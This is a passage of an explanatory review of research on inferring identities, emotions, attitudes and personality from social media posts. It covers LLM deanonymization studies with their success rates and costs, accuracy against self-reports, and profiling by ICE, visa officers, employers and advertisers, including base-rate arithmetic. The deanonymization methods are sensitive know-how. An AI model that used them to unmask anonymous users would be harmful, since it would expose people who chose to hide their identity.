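In real histories, the evidence may be less scattered than in SopriBench. Khan and colleagues had their software cite the comments behind each guess about the 208 Reddit users. It cited a median of about 3% of a person's comments per guess, or roughly a dozen for the average history of 450. An LLM got 51.9% of the traits right from the cited comments alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. The software got 84.6% right with the full history.

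Combining ordinary facts can also identify a person. Suppose Wendy's town has 60,000 adults. If one in ten takes the number 9 bus, 6,000 remain. If one in five of those rents a flat with a balcony, 1,200 remain, and if one in 50 of those works for a company that sells printers, 24 remain. If one in 200 people has a sister who ran a marathon last year, the expected number of matches falls to 0.12. So if Wendy fits the description, probably nobody else in town does. But a single error, such as wrongly deciding that she owned a house, would have made the software rule her out.

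### Linking an unnamed account to a person

Researchers were identifying people from combinations of seemingly anonymous data before LLMs existed. Sweeney calculated that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes that such work used to require expertise and a lot of labour, which limited how often anyone did it.

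In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested how far LLMs remove that limit. Their software compares what two sources reveal about their authors and names a match only if its confidence is high enough. The researchers mostly built tests whose answers they already knew, to avoid exposing people who were hiding their identity. For some tests, they took accounts that their owners had publicly linked to their real identities, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. For others, they split a Reddit user's comments into two sets and checked whether the software could match them.

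In one test, an LLM with web access tried to name 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, so its recall was 67% and its precision 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers argue that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, but that LLMs have lowered the price of doing so.

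The researchers also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which the company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The LLM named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They could check the names only by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

Larger tests used a fixed set of candidates. The table gives recall at 99% precision, which is the share of people the software identifies when it is set so that 99 of every 100 matches it names are right. The last column gives results for a comparison method modelled on the Netflix study.

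| What the software had to match | Candidates | Recall with LLMs | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Comments in Reddit's main film community to the same users' comments in smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 5,000 Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

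The film test was hard because the software used only opinions about films, and almost half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Posting more makes a person much easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

A larger pool of accounts offers only limited protection against identification. At 90% precision, the software identified 68.3% of the LinkedIn users when it had 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, and 55.2% when it had 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to about 45% for a million accounts, which is well beyond the range of their data.

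These methods rely mainly on what people write about, and less on their style. Davoudi and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty tweets by one person and asked whether other tweets were by the same author. Its F1 score averaged about 0.94 when the tweets by other people were chosen at random, but about 0.80 when they covered similar topics. A second account may therefore be harder to link to a person's first if it covers different topics and reveals none of the same facts.

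The recall figures probably overstate the risk to people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in their bio has little reason to be careful elsewhere, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. More computation at the reasoning stage improved the results, which suggests that the models did not rely only on memorized posts, but the researchers could not rule out memorization.

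Precision is harder to carry over to real searches, because in the main tests every person had a match among the candidates. In practice, the owner of an anonymous account may not be in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, where π is the share of people who do have a match:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the software correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match (T), matches 3% of them to the wrong person (M), and names someone for 2% of the people who have no match (F). If everyone has a match, precision is 94%. It falls to 70% if one person in ten has a match, and to 20% if one in 100 does. In that last case, four out of five named people would be the wrong ones.

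When few people have a match, software can compensate by answering less often. Lermen and colleagues report that theirs would still identify about 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that requires the software to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million people without a match. They tested it on only 5,000 such people. Even if it named nobody for any of them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

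## How well inferred feelings, attitudes and personality match what people report about themselves

Records can confirm a person's age or employer, but not how they felt when they wrote a post, whether they are undecided about a policy, or how outgoing they are. Researchers therefore ask people directly and compare the answers with what software or a reader infers from their words. The results range from no match to a fairly close one, and they depend heavily on what the people were writing about.

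### Feelings in single texts

Li and colleagues found that LLMs matched post authors' own emotion labels with a macro-F1 of only 0.40, while human readers scored 0.32 or less. Both did best when the author had put the feeling into words, such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the post had few clues. For example, one author chose love, excitement and optimism for a post that introduced a pet dove. Other mismatches came from Reddit comments shown without the surrounding conversation, and from authors who chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

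The test was fairly lenient, because people ticked the emotions they thought their own posts expressed. They may have felt other emotions that they left out of the posts.

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the feelings people named in their own Reddit posts as labels, so they did not have to ask anyone. They collected about 33,700 posts containing phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion, hid the emotion word, and had 14 language models guess it. GPT-4o guessed the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with the answers. RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model, did as well as GPT-4o did without examples.

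Exact matching counts "grateful" as wrong if the author wrote "thankful", so the researchers also compared the words on ten features: eight basic emotions, plus positive and negative tone. GPT-4o's word matched the author's on all ten features in 39% of cases without examples and 44% with them. More context did not help in a sample of 1,000 posts, where GPT-4o was correct about 35% of the time whether it had the full post, averaging 1,353 words, or an extract of about 353.

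Three experts on emotion then read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the author's word had different features, without knowing which word was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. The experts often disagreed with one another, and some of the differences were subtle, so a profile might lose little by using the model's word. But a label can look right to an expert and still differ from what the author said, so a company that tests its software by having experts approve the labels will miss such errors.

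Newer models do better when people write specifically about how they feel. The competition SemEval-2026 Task 2 used essays and lists of feeling words that US service-industry workers wrote in answer to the question "How are you feeling?" The workers also rated their feelings for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how calm or energetic). Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 and reached correlations with the writers' own ratings of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, the best overall result among 25 teams. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, reports an average correlation of 0.547 for a much smaller model that also used an emotion word list.

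These figures probably overstate how well GPT-5 would do on ordinary posts. Unlike most posts, the texts were answers to a question about the writer's feelings, and nearly half of the competition's training texts were just lists of feeling words.

The competition also tested forecasts of how each person's ratings would change next, for which the texts were of little use. A simple formula based only on the previous rating had a correlation of 0.615 with the next change in valence. The best system of Hryhoryeva and colleagues reached 0.675, also without using the texts. The previous rating predicts the change partly because someone who has just given the highest rating can only repeat it or go down.

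### How much of the gap is the software's fault

Inferred feelings may not match self-reports because the software misreads the text or because the text doesn't reveal the feeling. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 273 recorded spoken monologues. The speakers rated their own feelings immediately afterwards, and outside observers also rated the recordings.

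The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low. The observers' average ratings of valence agreed with the speakers' own at only 0.35, and their ratings of activation (roughly, arousal) did not agree at all. Language models working from transcripts scored up to 0.35 for valence, matching the observers, and up to 0.13 for activation. Because the observers were often wrong about the speakers, software trained to imitate observers will tend to reproduce their mistakes.

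The match was much closer when people spoke about something that mattered to them. One open LLM scored 0.8 for valence on the monologues rated most personally significant, and close to zero on those rated low. The exact figures are uncertain because the same LLM assigned the significance ratings, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors. If the pattern holds for social media, a post about a bereavement would be much better evidence of its author's feelings than a post about a late bus.

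### Counting emotion words over many posts

Studies that counted emotion words over longer periods found only weak relationships with people's own reports, even though combining many posts, as a profile usually does, should remove some of the random error in single ones. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, the use of positive and negative words correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2 with answers to a standard questionnaire about their emotions.

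In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) ran four studies in which young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. These reports did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, or vice versa. When the researchers simulated larger datasets, statistically significant relationships appeared with enough observations, but in three of the six models they went in the wrong direction, so more data could make a wrong conclusion look better supported.

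People's ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts did contain some information about feelings that word counts didn't capture. LLMs may be able to detect it too.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, studied life satisfaction, which changes more slowly than mood. Their sample was 2,612 Facebook users who had written at least 30 status updates and completed a five-question survey of life satisfaction. Their program added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word, then averaged the result over each person's updates. This average had a correlation of 0.21 with life satisfaction. The share of negative updates correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (-0.23) than the share of positive ones did (0.08), perhaps because many people post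 cheerful things whatever they think of their lives.

A fuller model that also used the topics of the posts reached 0.36 on 739 users held out of the training data, a clear improvement over counting words. But its predictions for individual users were only slightly more accurate than those of a baseline that gave everyone practically the same score. The model's typical error was 1.30 points and the baseline's was 1.37, on survey scores that ranged from 1.2 to 6.8.

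### Attitudes in tweets and surveys

Joseph and colleagues compared tweets by 1,129 Americans with the same people's survey answers. They used human readers instead of software to label 1,372 tweets for the writer's stance on Donald Trump, face masks, pandemic lockdowns or COVID-19 vaccines. The results therefore indicate how well careful readers can infer a stance from one tweet per person on each topic, but not how much a longer history would help.

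When people took a clear position, their tweets and survey answers often matched. People who opposed Trump or supported masks or vaccines in the survey almost always got the same label from their tweets. Excluding neutral survey answers, more than 90% of the people whose tweets looked pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had taken that side in the survey. But about 30% of those whose tweets looked pro-vaccine had given anti-vaccine answers, and about a quarter of those whose tweets looked anti-Trump said they had voted for him or would. These percentages depend partly on the sample, which was deliberately balanced between the two sides.

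On all four topics, the readers identified almost none of the people whom the survey classed as neutral. One reason may be that "neutral" included many people with mild opinions. On vaccines, it covered 44% of respondents, including those who were "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely" to get vaccinated. On lockdowns, it covered the 37% whose average answer fell between strong approval and strong disapproval. Someone who mildly supported closing restaurants, and said so on Twitter, could therefore count as a neutral person whom the readers had missed.

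Joseph and colleagues give three causes for the mismatches between tweets and surveys: timing, differences in what the two measure, and mistakes in both.

Opinions can change between a survey answer and a tweet. Most of the survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020, when official guidance was still developing, while most of the tweets came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. In many vaccine tweets, people announced that they had just been vaccinated, and some of them had earlier said in the survey that they were unwilling. But timing cannot explain all the mismatches, because when people took the survey twice, their two answers agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did over a similar interval.

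Surveys and tweets also measure different things. Survey respondents all answer the same question at regular intervals, whereas people tweet when they have something to say and an audience for it. Where the two disagreed, people consistently appeared more liberal in their tweets than in their survey answers. The researchers suggest that Twitter's left-leaning user base may affect which opinions people are willing to express there. Opinions on lockdowns were especially hard to compare because the survey covered four specific restrictions, while many tweets were about other consequences, such as homeschooling.

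The readers also misjudged some tweets, and respondents may have answered survey questions inaccurately or given someone else's username. The researchers removed obvious cases, such as company accounts and usernames that more than one respondent gave, but could not confirm who owned every account.

Better software might misread fewer posts, but it could not find opinions that people never posted. The survey respondents supplied 15,160 usernames that passed the researchers' checks. Only 52% of these accounts had sent any tweets, and only about 9% had sent one that matched the researchers' vaccine keywords. For the other 91%, a profiler would have to guess any view on vaccines from something else.

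### Personality

Most research on inferring personality uses the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (empathy and cooperation) and neuroticism (emotional instability). People get a score for each trait from a questionnaire, in which they rate how well statements such as "tends to be lazy" describe them.

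Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality traits from Facebook posts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inferred scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. Openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to infer.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) argues that social media posts make personality research more realistic because they reflect real behaviour. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, however, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models decide whether each trait was present or absent in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and found no combination of model and instruction that was consistently reliable. None beat the best systems from before LLMs, which scored around 0.6 on a task where guessing would score about 0.5. Describing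 the traits in more detail reduced invalid answers but made the models too likely to say that a trait was present.

Some of these failures come from the design of the test. In the Facebook data, the cutoff between "present" and "absent" fell among the most common scores, so many people on opposite sides of it had nearly the same personality score. Half of the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer. The shorter of the two instructions also told the models to judge the text rather than the person, although the correct answers described the person.

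*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), by Zhu, Jin and Coifman, found weak agreement with self-reports even when the texts were longer and more personal. In interviews, 555 US adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and three LLMs inferred the Big Five traits from the transcripts. The analysis covered the 518 people with complete questionnaires. The highest correlation with the questionnaires was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. One model's scores for extraversion and neuroticism had correlations of -0.10, meaning that people it rated higher on these traits tended to rate themselves slightly lower.

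The questionnaire had only ten questions, two for each trait, so its scores are imprecise. The models were also fairly small or inexpensive, and today's best may do better. But the study is a useful warning that two measures can make poor inferences look good.

GPT-4o Mini gave consistent trait scores when run three times on the same interviews, with agreement of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. A user who repeated the analysis would get much the same scores and might take this as a sign that the scores were accurate.

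The other measure is how often the models came within one point of the person's own answer, which was more than 70% of the time on most of the individual questions. But on a scale from 1 to 5, always guessing 3 would come within one point of everyone who chose 2, 3 or 4. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.10 for most questions.

Asking people suitable questions seems to work better than analysing text they wrote for other reasons. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on subjects such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The scores inferred from these conversations correlated with a 50-question personality test at 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion, with the other traits in between. These figures are imprecise because the sample was small, and the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.04 to 0.64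 for agreeableness and 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion.

The participants rated the inferred and questionnaire scores as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Since the two sets of scores often differed, people evidently accept more than one description of themselves, so a profile that its subject finds convincing may still be inaccurate.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for. Variance is a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another. For a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is:

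0.3² = 0.09

Personality scores inferred from Facebook posts would account for about 9% of the variance in questionnaire scores. The other 91% comes from differences that the inferred scores do not capture, including errors in the questionnaire.

Suppose extraversion scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. Before Wendy's posts are analysed, the best guess for her score is 50, with a 95% chance that her true score is between about 30 and 70. Software then analyses her posts and rates her one standard deviation more extraverted than average. If the correlation between the software's ratings and true scores is 0.3, the best estimate rises by only 0.3 × 10, to 53, and the 95% range becomes about 34 to 72, so she could still easily be an introvert.

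The table applies the same reasoning to several results above. The last column shows how often the software would correctly place people in the upper or lower half of the population, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Inference | Correlation | Variance accounted for | People placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction from the tone of Facebook updates (Chen and colleagues) | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
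| Personality from Facebook posts (Peters and Matz) | About 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| Life satisfaction from tone and topics (Chen and colleagues) | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
| Extraversion from guided conversations (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.58 | 34% | 70% |
| Valence from answers to "How are you feeling?" (Hryhoryeva and colleagues) | 0.67 | 44% | 73% |

The percentages in the last row are rougher than the others because that row's correlation combines differences between people with changes in the same person over time.

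A correlation of 0.3 can still be useful. If an advertiser shows an advert for a party holiday to the half of users with the higher inferred extraversion scores, about 60% of them will be more extraverted than average, which may be worth the cost. The same score is a poor basis for telling an employer that a particular applicant is an extravert.

### Errors in self-reports

Some of the mismatch comes from the self-reports. In *From Affect to Values*, Chen and Ye (2025) note that people may give socially acceptable answers, have mistaken beliefs about themselves or misremember how they felt. They argue that counting words is more objective because it relies on observable language.

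The counts measure the words objectively, but people choose their words partly to make an impression. Of the 2,612 Facebook users in the life-satisfaction study, 2,088 had written more positive updates than negative ones. Chen and colleagues think people were reluctant to share negative or intimate things with a large audience. If someone exaggerates their happiness both on Facebook and in a questionnaire, the two results will match even though neither is accurate.

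Random errors in a questionnaire have a different effect, since they lower the correlation even if the software is good. Life-satisfaction scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the same people's scores two months later and 0.54 after four years. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Applied to the fuller Facebook model, it gives:

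0.36 / √0.84 = 0.39

0.36 / √0.54 = 0.49

Even at the higher figure, the model accounts for only about 24% of the variance. That figure is probably an overestimate, because some people's life satisfaction really does change over four years, and the correction treats all of that change as error.

Sometimes posts and self-reports are both accurate but describe different moments. Chen and colleagues found that Facebook updates about chores were more positive than average, whereas an earlier study that asked people how they felt while doing chores found the opposite. People may post about cleaning the kitchen after they have finished and are pleased with the result.

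How people are asked to report their feelings also matters. El-Tawil and colleagues also used a set of acted conversations whose speakers had rated their feelings after watching the recordings. Agreement on valence between these speakers and outside observers was 0.78, compared with 0.35 for speakers who had rated their feelings immediately after speaking. Part of the difference is probably because actors make emotions easy to see, but people watching themselves on video may also judge their feelings partly as an observer would.

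Some evidence suggests that inferred scores can be informative even when they disagree with self-reports. Among 386 Facebook users who also completed a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, the correlation with those symptoms was -0.23 for inferred life satisfaction and -0.27 for self-reported life satisfaction. The inferred score was therefore almost as good a predictor, although both were weak.

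Researchers can also ask people who know the person about their personality. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study by Derner and colleagues in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short texts and completed a questionnaire, and their partners completed one about them. The partners, and outside readers of the texts, judged personality more accurately than GPT-4, which rarely gave anyone a low score. A partner's opinion can be wrong too, but it does not depend on how the person answers questions about themselves. If several such sources matched a profile but not the person's own answers, that would be better evidence for the profile than the software's score alone.

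### Why group averages can be accurate

Software that judges one person's mood poorly can still track the average mood of thousands very well. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared comments in the forum of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper, with a mood survey on its website. Readers reported their mood 268,128 times over 20 days in November 2020. The daily share of positive reports had a correlation of 0.93 with the average daily tone of 452,013 comments, measured with a word list and a trained classifier. Day-to-day changes also matched closely.

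The researchers repeated the comparison with tweets by Austrian users, excluding accounts with more than 5,000 followers, and found a correlation of 0.63. Raising the limit to 100,000 followers increased the correlation to 0.71. With that higher limit, comparing each day's survey with the next day's tweets increased it to 0.90, possibly because news took longer to spread on Twitter. The 0.63 is the safest figure because the researchers had planned only that comparison in advance.

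A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose each person's mood on a given day is the sum of a shared part, such as a reaction to the news, and a personal part that varies nine times as much. The tone of their posts is the sum of the same shared part and their own writing habits, which also vary nine times as much and have nothing to do with their mood. For a single person, the correlation between mood and tone is:

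1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Averaging over 100 people divides the variance of the personal parts by 100, and the correlation between the daily averages becomes:

1 / (1 + 9/100) = 0.92

With 1,000 people, the correlation is 0.99. Averaging cancels out personal differences and leaves only the shared reaction to the news, so the software is no better at reading individuals. A high correlation for daily averages is therefore no evidence that the software can tell how one person feels. Pellert and colleagues note that earlier studies of individuals found only low to moderate correlations between the tone of people's posts and their answers to questionnaires about emotions.

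Averages are accurate only if the errors cancel out. In the newspaper forum, the word list's count of negative words correlated at just 0.03 with the survey, although the same list worked much better on tweets. The researchers suspect that forum users often complained in Austrian dialect, which the list did not include. Comparisons between places have also been less successful than comparisons between days. Earlier studies found only moderate correlations between the tone of a region's posts and its residents' life satisfaction.

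## Decisions based on profiles, and how many people they misjudge

An advertiser that misjudges Wendy wastes the price of one advert, but if a visa officer or a police force misjudges her, she suffers the consequences and may never find out why. The number of such mistakes depends on how accurate the software is and how rare the organisation's targets are. It is usually easier to learn what an organisation asked for or bought than what its staff did with the results.

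### What ICE asked for

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that enforces immigration law inside the United States. In November 2024, it put out a request for companies that could monitor online comments for threats, The Independent reported. ICE said in its statement of objectives that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years, and that much of the activity began online but had since spread to physical attacks on ICE facilities and employees' homes.

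Much of the request concerned people who make threats. ICE wanted a report on each person within 24 hours, including their full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses and employer where available. It also wanted psychological profiles, any sign of a "proclivity for violence", and anything suggesting they might carry out a threat, such as "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies.

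Other parts covered ordinary criticism. ICE asked the contractor to classify social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and to report the "total number of negative references to ICE". This count doesn't require names, but the same contractor would also write the reports on individuals. ICE wanted it to identify people whose language had reached "a level of concern", a phrase that leaves a lot to the contractor's judgement.

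Negative references are also a poor measure of hostility. The post "Horrible attack on the ICE office last night" is negative and names the agency, but its author probably sides with the staff.

ICE restricted the contractor to public sources and told it not to interact with users or get around access restrictions. These limits are hard to reconcile with two other requirements, that the contractor provide content from deleted messages and work out which websites people had visited before they made a threat.

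In June 2025, ICE invited small businesses to describe how they could do this work, in its notice *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025). The work statement from that May went further and in effect called for sentiment profiles of individual users. Contractors were to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

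On 1 December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center published an investigation of that work statement and of a privacy assessment from August 2025. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the finding that ICE had authorised contractors to monitor public posts in real time. ICE does not notify the people whose posts it collects. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the government had sought daily summaries of "negative references to ICE".

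ICE also states in the privacy assessment that all the tools search for threat-based keywords, according to YAC News. If so, this limits contractors to much less than the "all social media activities" mentioned in the work statement. But keywords can't distinguish a threat from a news report about one.

### What ICE bought

ICE had been buying this kind of service for years. The Intercept found that the 2024 request was nearly identical to a 2020 request that led to a contract with the company Barbaricum. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists that contract as running from March 2020 to September 2025 and worth up to $6.03 million.

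In September 2025, ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, in an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years. YAC News reports that the contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff. Amivero passed the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse, according to Talking Points Memo's *ICE’s Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

The order doesn't prove that ICE received everything it asked for. In PBS's *ICE Is Watching* (2026), the *Journal* reporter Hannah Critchfield said contractors produce daily reports, urgent alerts, and dossiers on people whose posts they consider potentially threatening. She did not mention sentiment scores, so it is unclear whether a "negative" label has ever led ICE to investigate anyone.

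### What ICE has done

The contract belongs to ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which is best known for investigating misconduct by ICE employees. An ICE official said in court that the office had investigated 131 cases of threats and doxxing between January 2025 and March 2026, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Office Of Professional Responsibility Ditches ICE Oversight* (2026). Doxxing usually means publishing someone's private details, such as their address, but DHS has also used the word for posting footage of officers at work.

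Talking Points Memo reports that DHS has sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify anonymous critics. For example, DHS sought the details of 11 Reddit accounts but withdrew the requests after Reddit objected. The *Journal* found ten people who had fought such demands, some successfully, and none of the ten had been charged.

The best-documented case involves Paigelynne Gonyea, a poll worker in Syracuse, New York. NPR's *She posted about ICE* (2026) reports that two agents came to her polling place during the June 2026 primary with a file that listed her address, date of birth, height, weight and eye colour. They asked her to sign a notice warning that she might have broken a law against threatening federal officers, but she refused.

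Gonyea says the agents confirmed they had come about a post on Jonathan Ross, the ICE officer who shot and killed Renée Macklin Good in Minneapolis. Gonyea had posted his photo, credited a newspaper with identifying him, and called for his indictment. DHS later said she had published an officer's address, which she denies. DHS showed Critchfield a partly blacked-out screenshot of a different post, but neither Gonyea nor the *Journal* could confirm that the post had existed. Mannion, a member of Congress, wrote to DHS that the warning notice contained errors and lacked specifics.

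It isn't publicly known whether software found Gonyea's post. Any of her more than 33,000 Instagram followers could have reported it. Agents also tracked down another critic, David Streever, over an email he had sent to ICE's acting director, which required no social media monitoring to find. These cases are evidence of how ICE treats some critics, but they provide little evidence of how accurate its contractors' software is.

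Some of the threats are real. Critchfield mentions an Oklahoma man convicted of threatening on X to kill federal agents. DHS says death threats against ICE officers have risen by 8,000%, but YAC News reports that DHS would not give the annual count behind that figure. An 8,000% rise could mean going from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, and far more flags would be right in the second case.

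Authorities also use posts to track public opinion without necessarily singling anyone out. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* describes briefings by a Louisiana state intelligence centre on how people felt about immigration raids in New Orleans. This use may be more reliable than profiling individuals, because averages over many people can be accurate even when individual scores are inaccurate.

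### Visa applicants and travellers

The United States has asked nearly all visa applicants for their social media usernames since 2019. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists steps the State Department took in 2025. In March it began a programme called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas", and told consular officers to check the social media of all student-visa applicants. In September it told the officers to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' comments on the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

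In June 2025 the department also told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. That December it extended the checks to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and to their families. The same month, US Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring visitors who don't need a visa to list the social media accounts they had used in the past five years. Listing them had been optional.

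These checks cover opinions as well as threats. An officer or a program judging whether someone is "pro-Hamas" has to infer their stance, and can get it wrong by misreading sarcasm, a quotation or a repost. Under the first Trump administration and Biden, ICE also used the contractor Giant Oak to look for "derogatory" posts about the United States, and The Intercept reports that these posts informed immigration decisions.

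There is little public evidence that such vetting works. DHS officials rarely discuss its effectiveness, according to the Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*. In 2017 the department's inspector general found that its pilot programmes lacked criteria for measuring success. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, a DHS agency, had tested social media checks on refugees. It reported in 2016 that in three of four programmes the accounts showed no clear links to national security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats.

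More data from the same process might not settle the question. If an officer wrongly refuses a harmless applicant, the applicant stays abroad and has no chance to prove the officer wrong. The department can count its refusals without knowing how many were mistakes.

People may also lose travel privileges they already have. Two critics of ICE with large Instagram followings said they had lost Global Entry, which speeds up border checks for approved travellers, after posting about the agency. Connecticut Public (2026) broadcast their account but cautioned that a link between the posts and the loss is hard to prove.

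### Employers

In a 2018 survey for the job site CareerBuilder, 70% of US employers said they looked at candidates' social media. In most cases a recruiter probably read a few pages, but some companies have sold automated scores. That year, Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* on Predictim, a start-up that used babysitters' posts to rate their risk of drug abuse, bullying or having a "bad attitude". One babysitter scored two out of five for bullying and disrespect, and the company's report gave no reason.

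Ratings like these are useful to an employer only if they predict how well people will do the job. Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, saved the Facebook profiles of students who were applying for jobs and asked recruiters to rate them. They later compared these ratings with those from the students' supervisors at work. The correlations ranged from -0.13 to -0.04, so applicants whom recruiters had rated highly did no better than the others, and possibly slightly worse. The recruiters' ratings also did not predict who would leave, and they tended to favour women and white applicants.

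*What's on Job Seekers' Social Media Sites?* (2020), a later study by several of the same researchers, found that training recruiters and giving them fixed criteria did not improve their predictions of job performance. It also found that Facebook pages often revealed applicants' age, ethnicity or religion. US employers generally may not consider this information, but recruiters can't easily ignore it once they have seen it.

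Kluemper, Rosen and Mossholder (2012) did find that personality ratings based on Facebook pages were related to job performance, but their sample was small. All three studies used human raters. An LLM can read far more posts than a recruiter, but personality scores inferred from posts correlate only weakly with people's own questionnaire answers, and personality itself is only modestly related to job performance.

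### Advertisers

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook employees had prepared for a bank. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could monitor posts and photos to work out when young people, including some as young as 14, felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless".

Facebook called the report misleading. It said it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also acknowledged that the research had not gone through its usual review. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can measure moods without selling adverts based on them. The leak is evidence of what Facebook studied and told a client about, but it doesn't show that any advertiser targeted unhappy teenagers.

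More evidence supports targeting based on personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, matched Facebook adverts to traits inferred from people's likes and reported up to 50% more purchases than with mismatched adverts. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had selected who saw each advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

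One of those campaigns reached about 3.1 million people, and 390 of them bought something. An advertiser can make money even if it is wrong about nearly everyone, because an unwanted advert costs very little. The inference about teenagers' moods, however, could do the most harm when it is right, because a teenager who feels useless may be easier to sell a diet product to.

### Why most flags are wrong when threats are rare

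A security agency can't ignore its errors as easily as an advertiser can. Suppose software checks 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people who pose a real threat. It flags 90% of those people and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe ICE's software or any other real system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
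| No threat | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 pose a threat, so precision is 0.9%. The company that sells the software could still truthfully say that it classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% correctly.

Even if the software found all 100 real threats, precision would rise only to 1.0%. For half its flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless account in 11,000. To be 95% confident of an error rate that low, a tester would have to run it on roughly 33,000 harmless accounts without a false flag.

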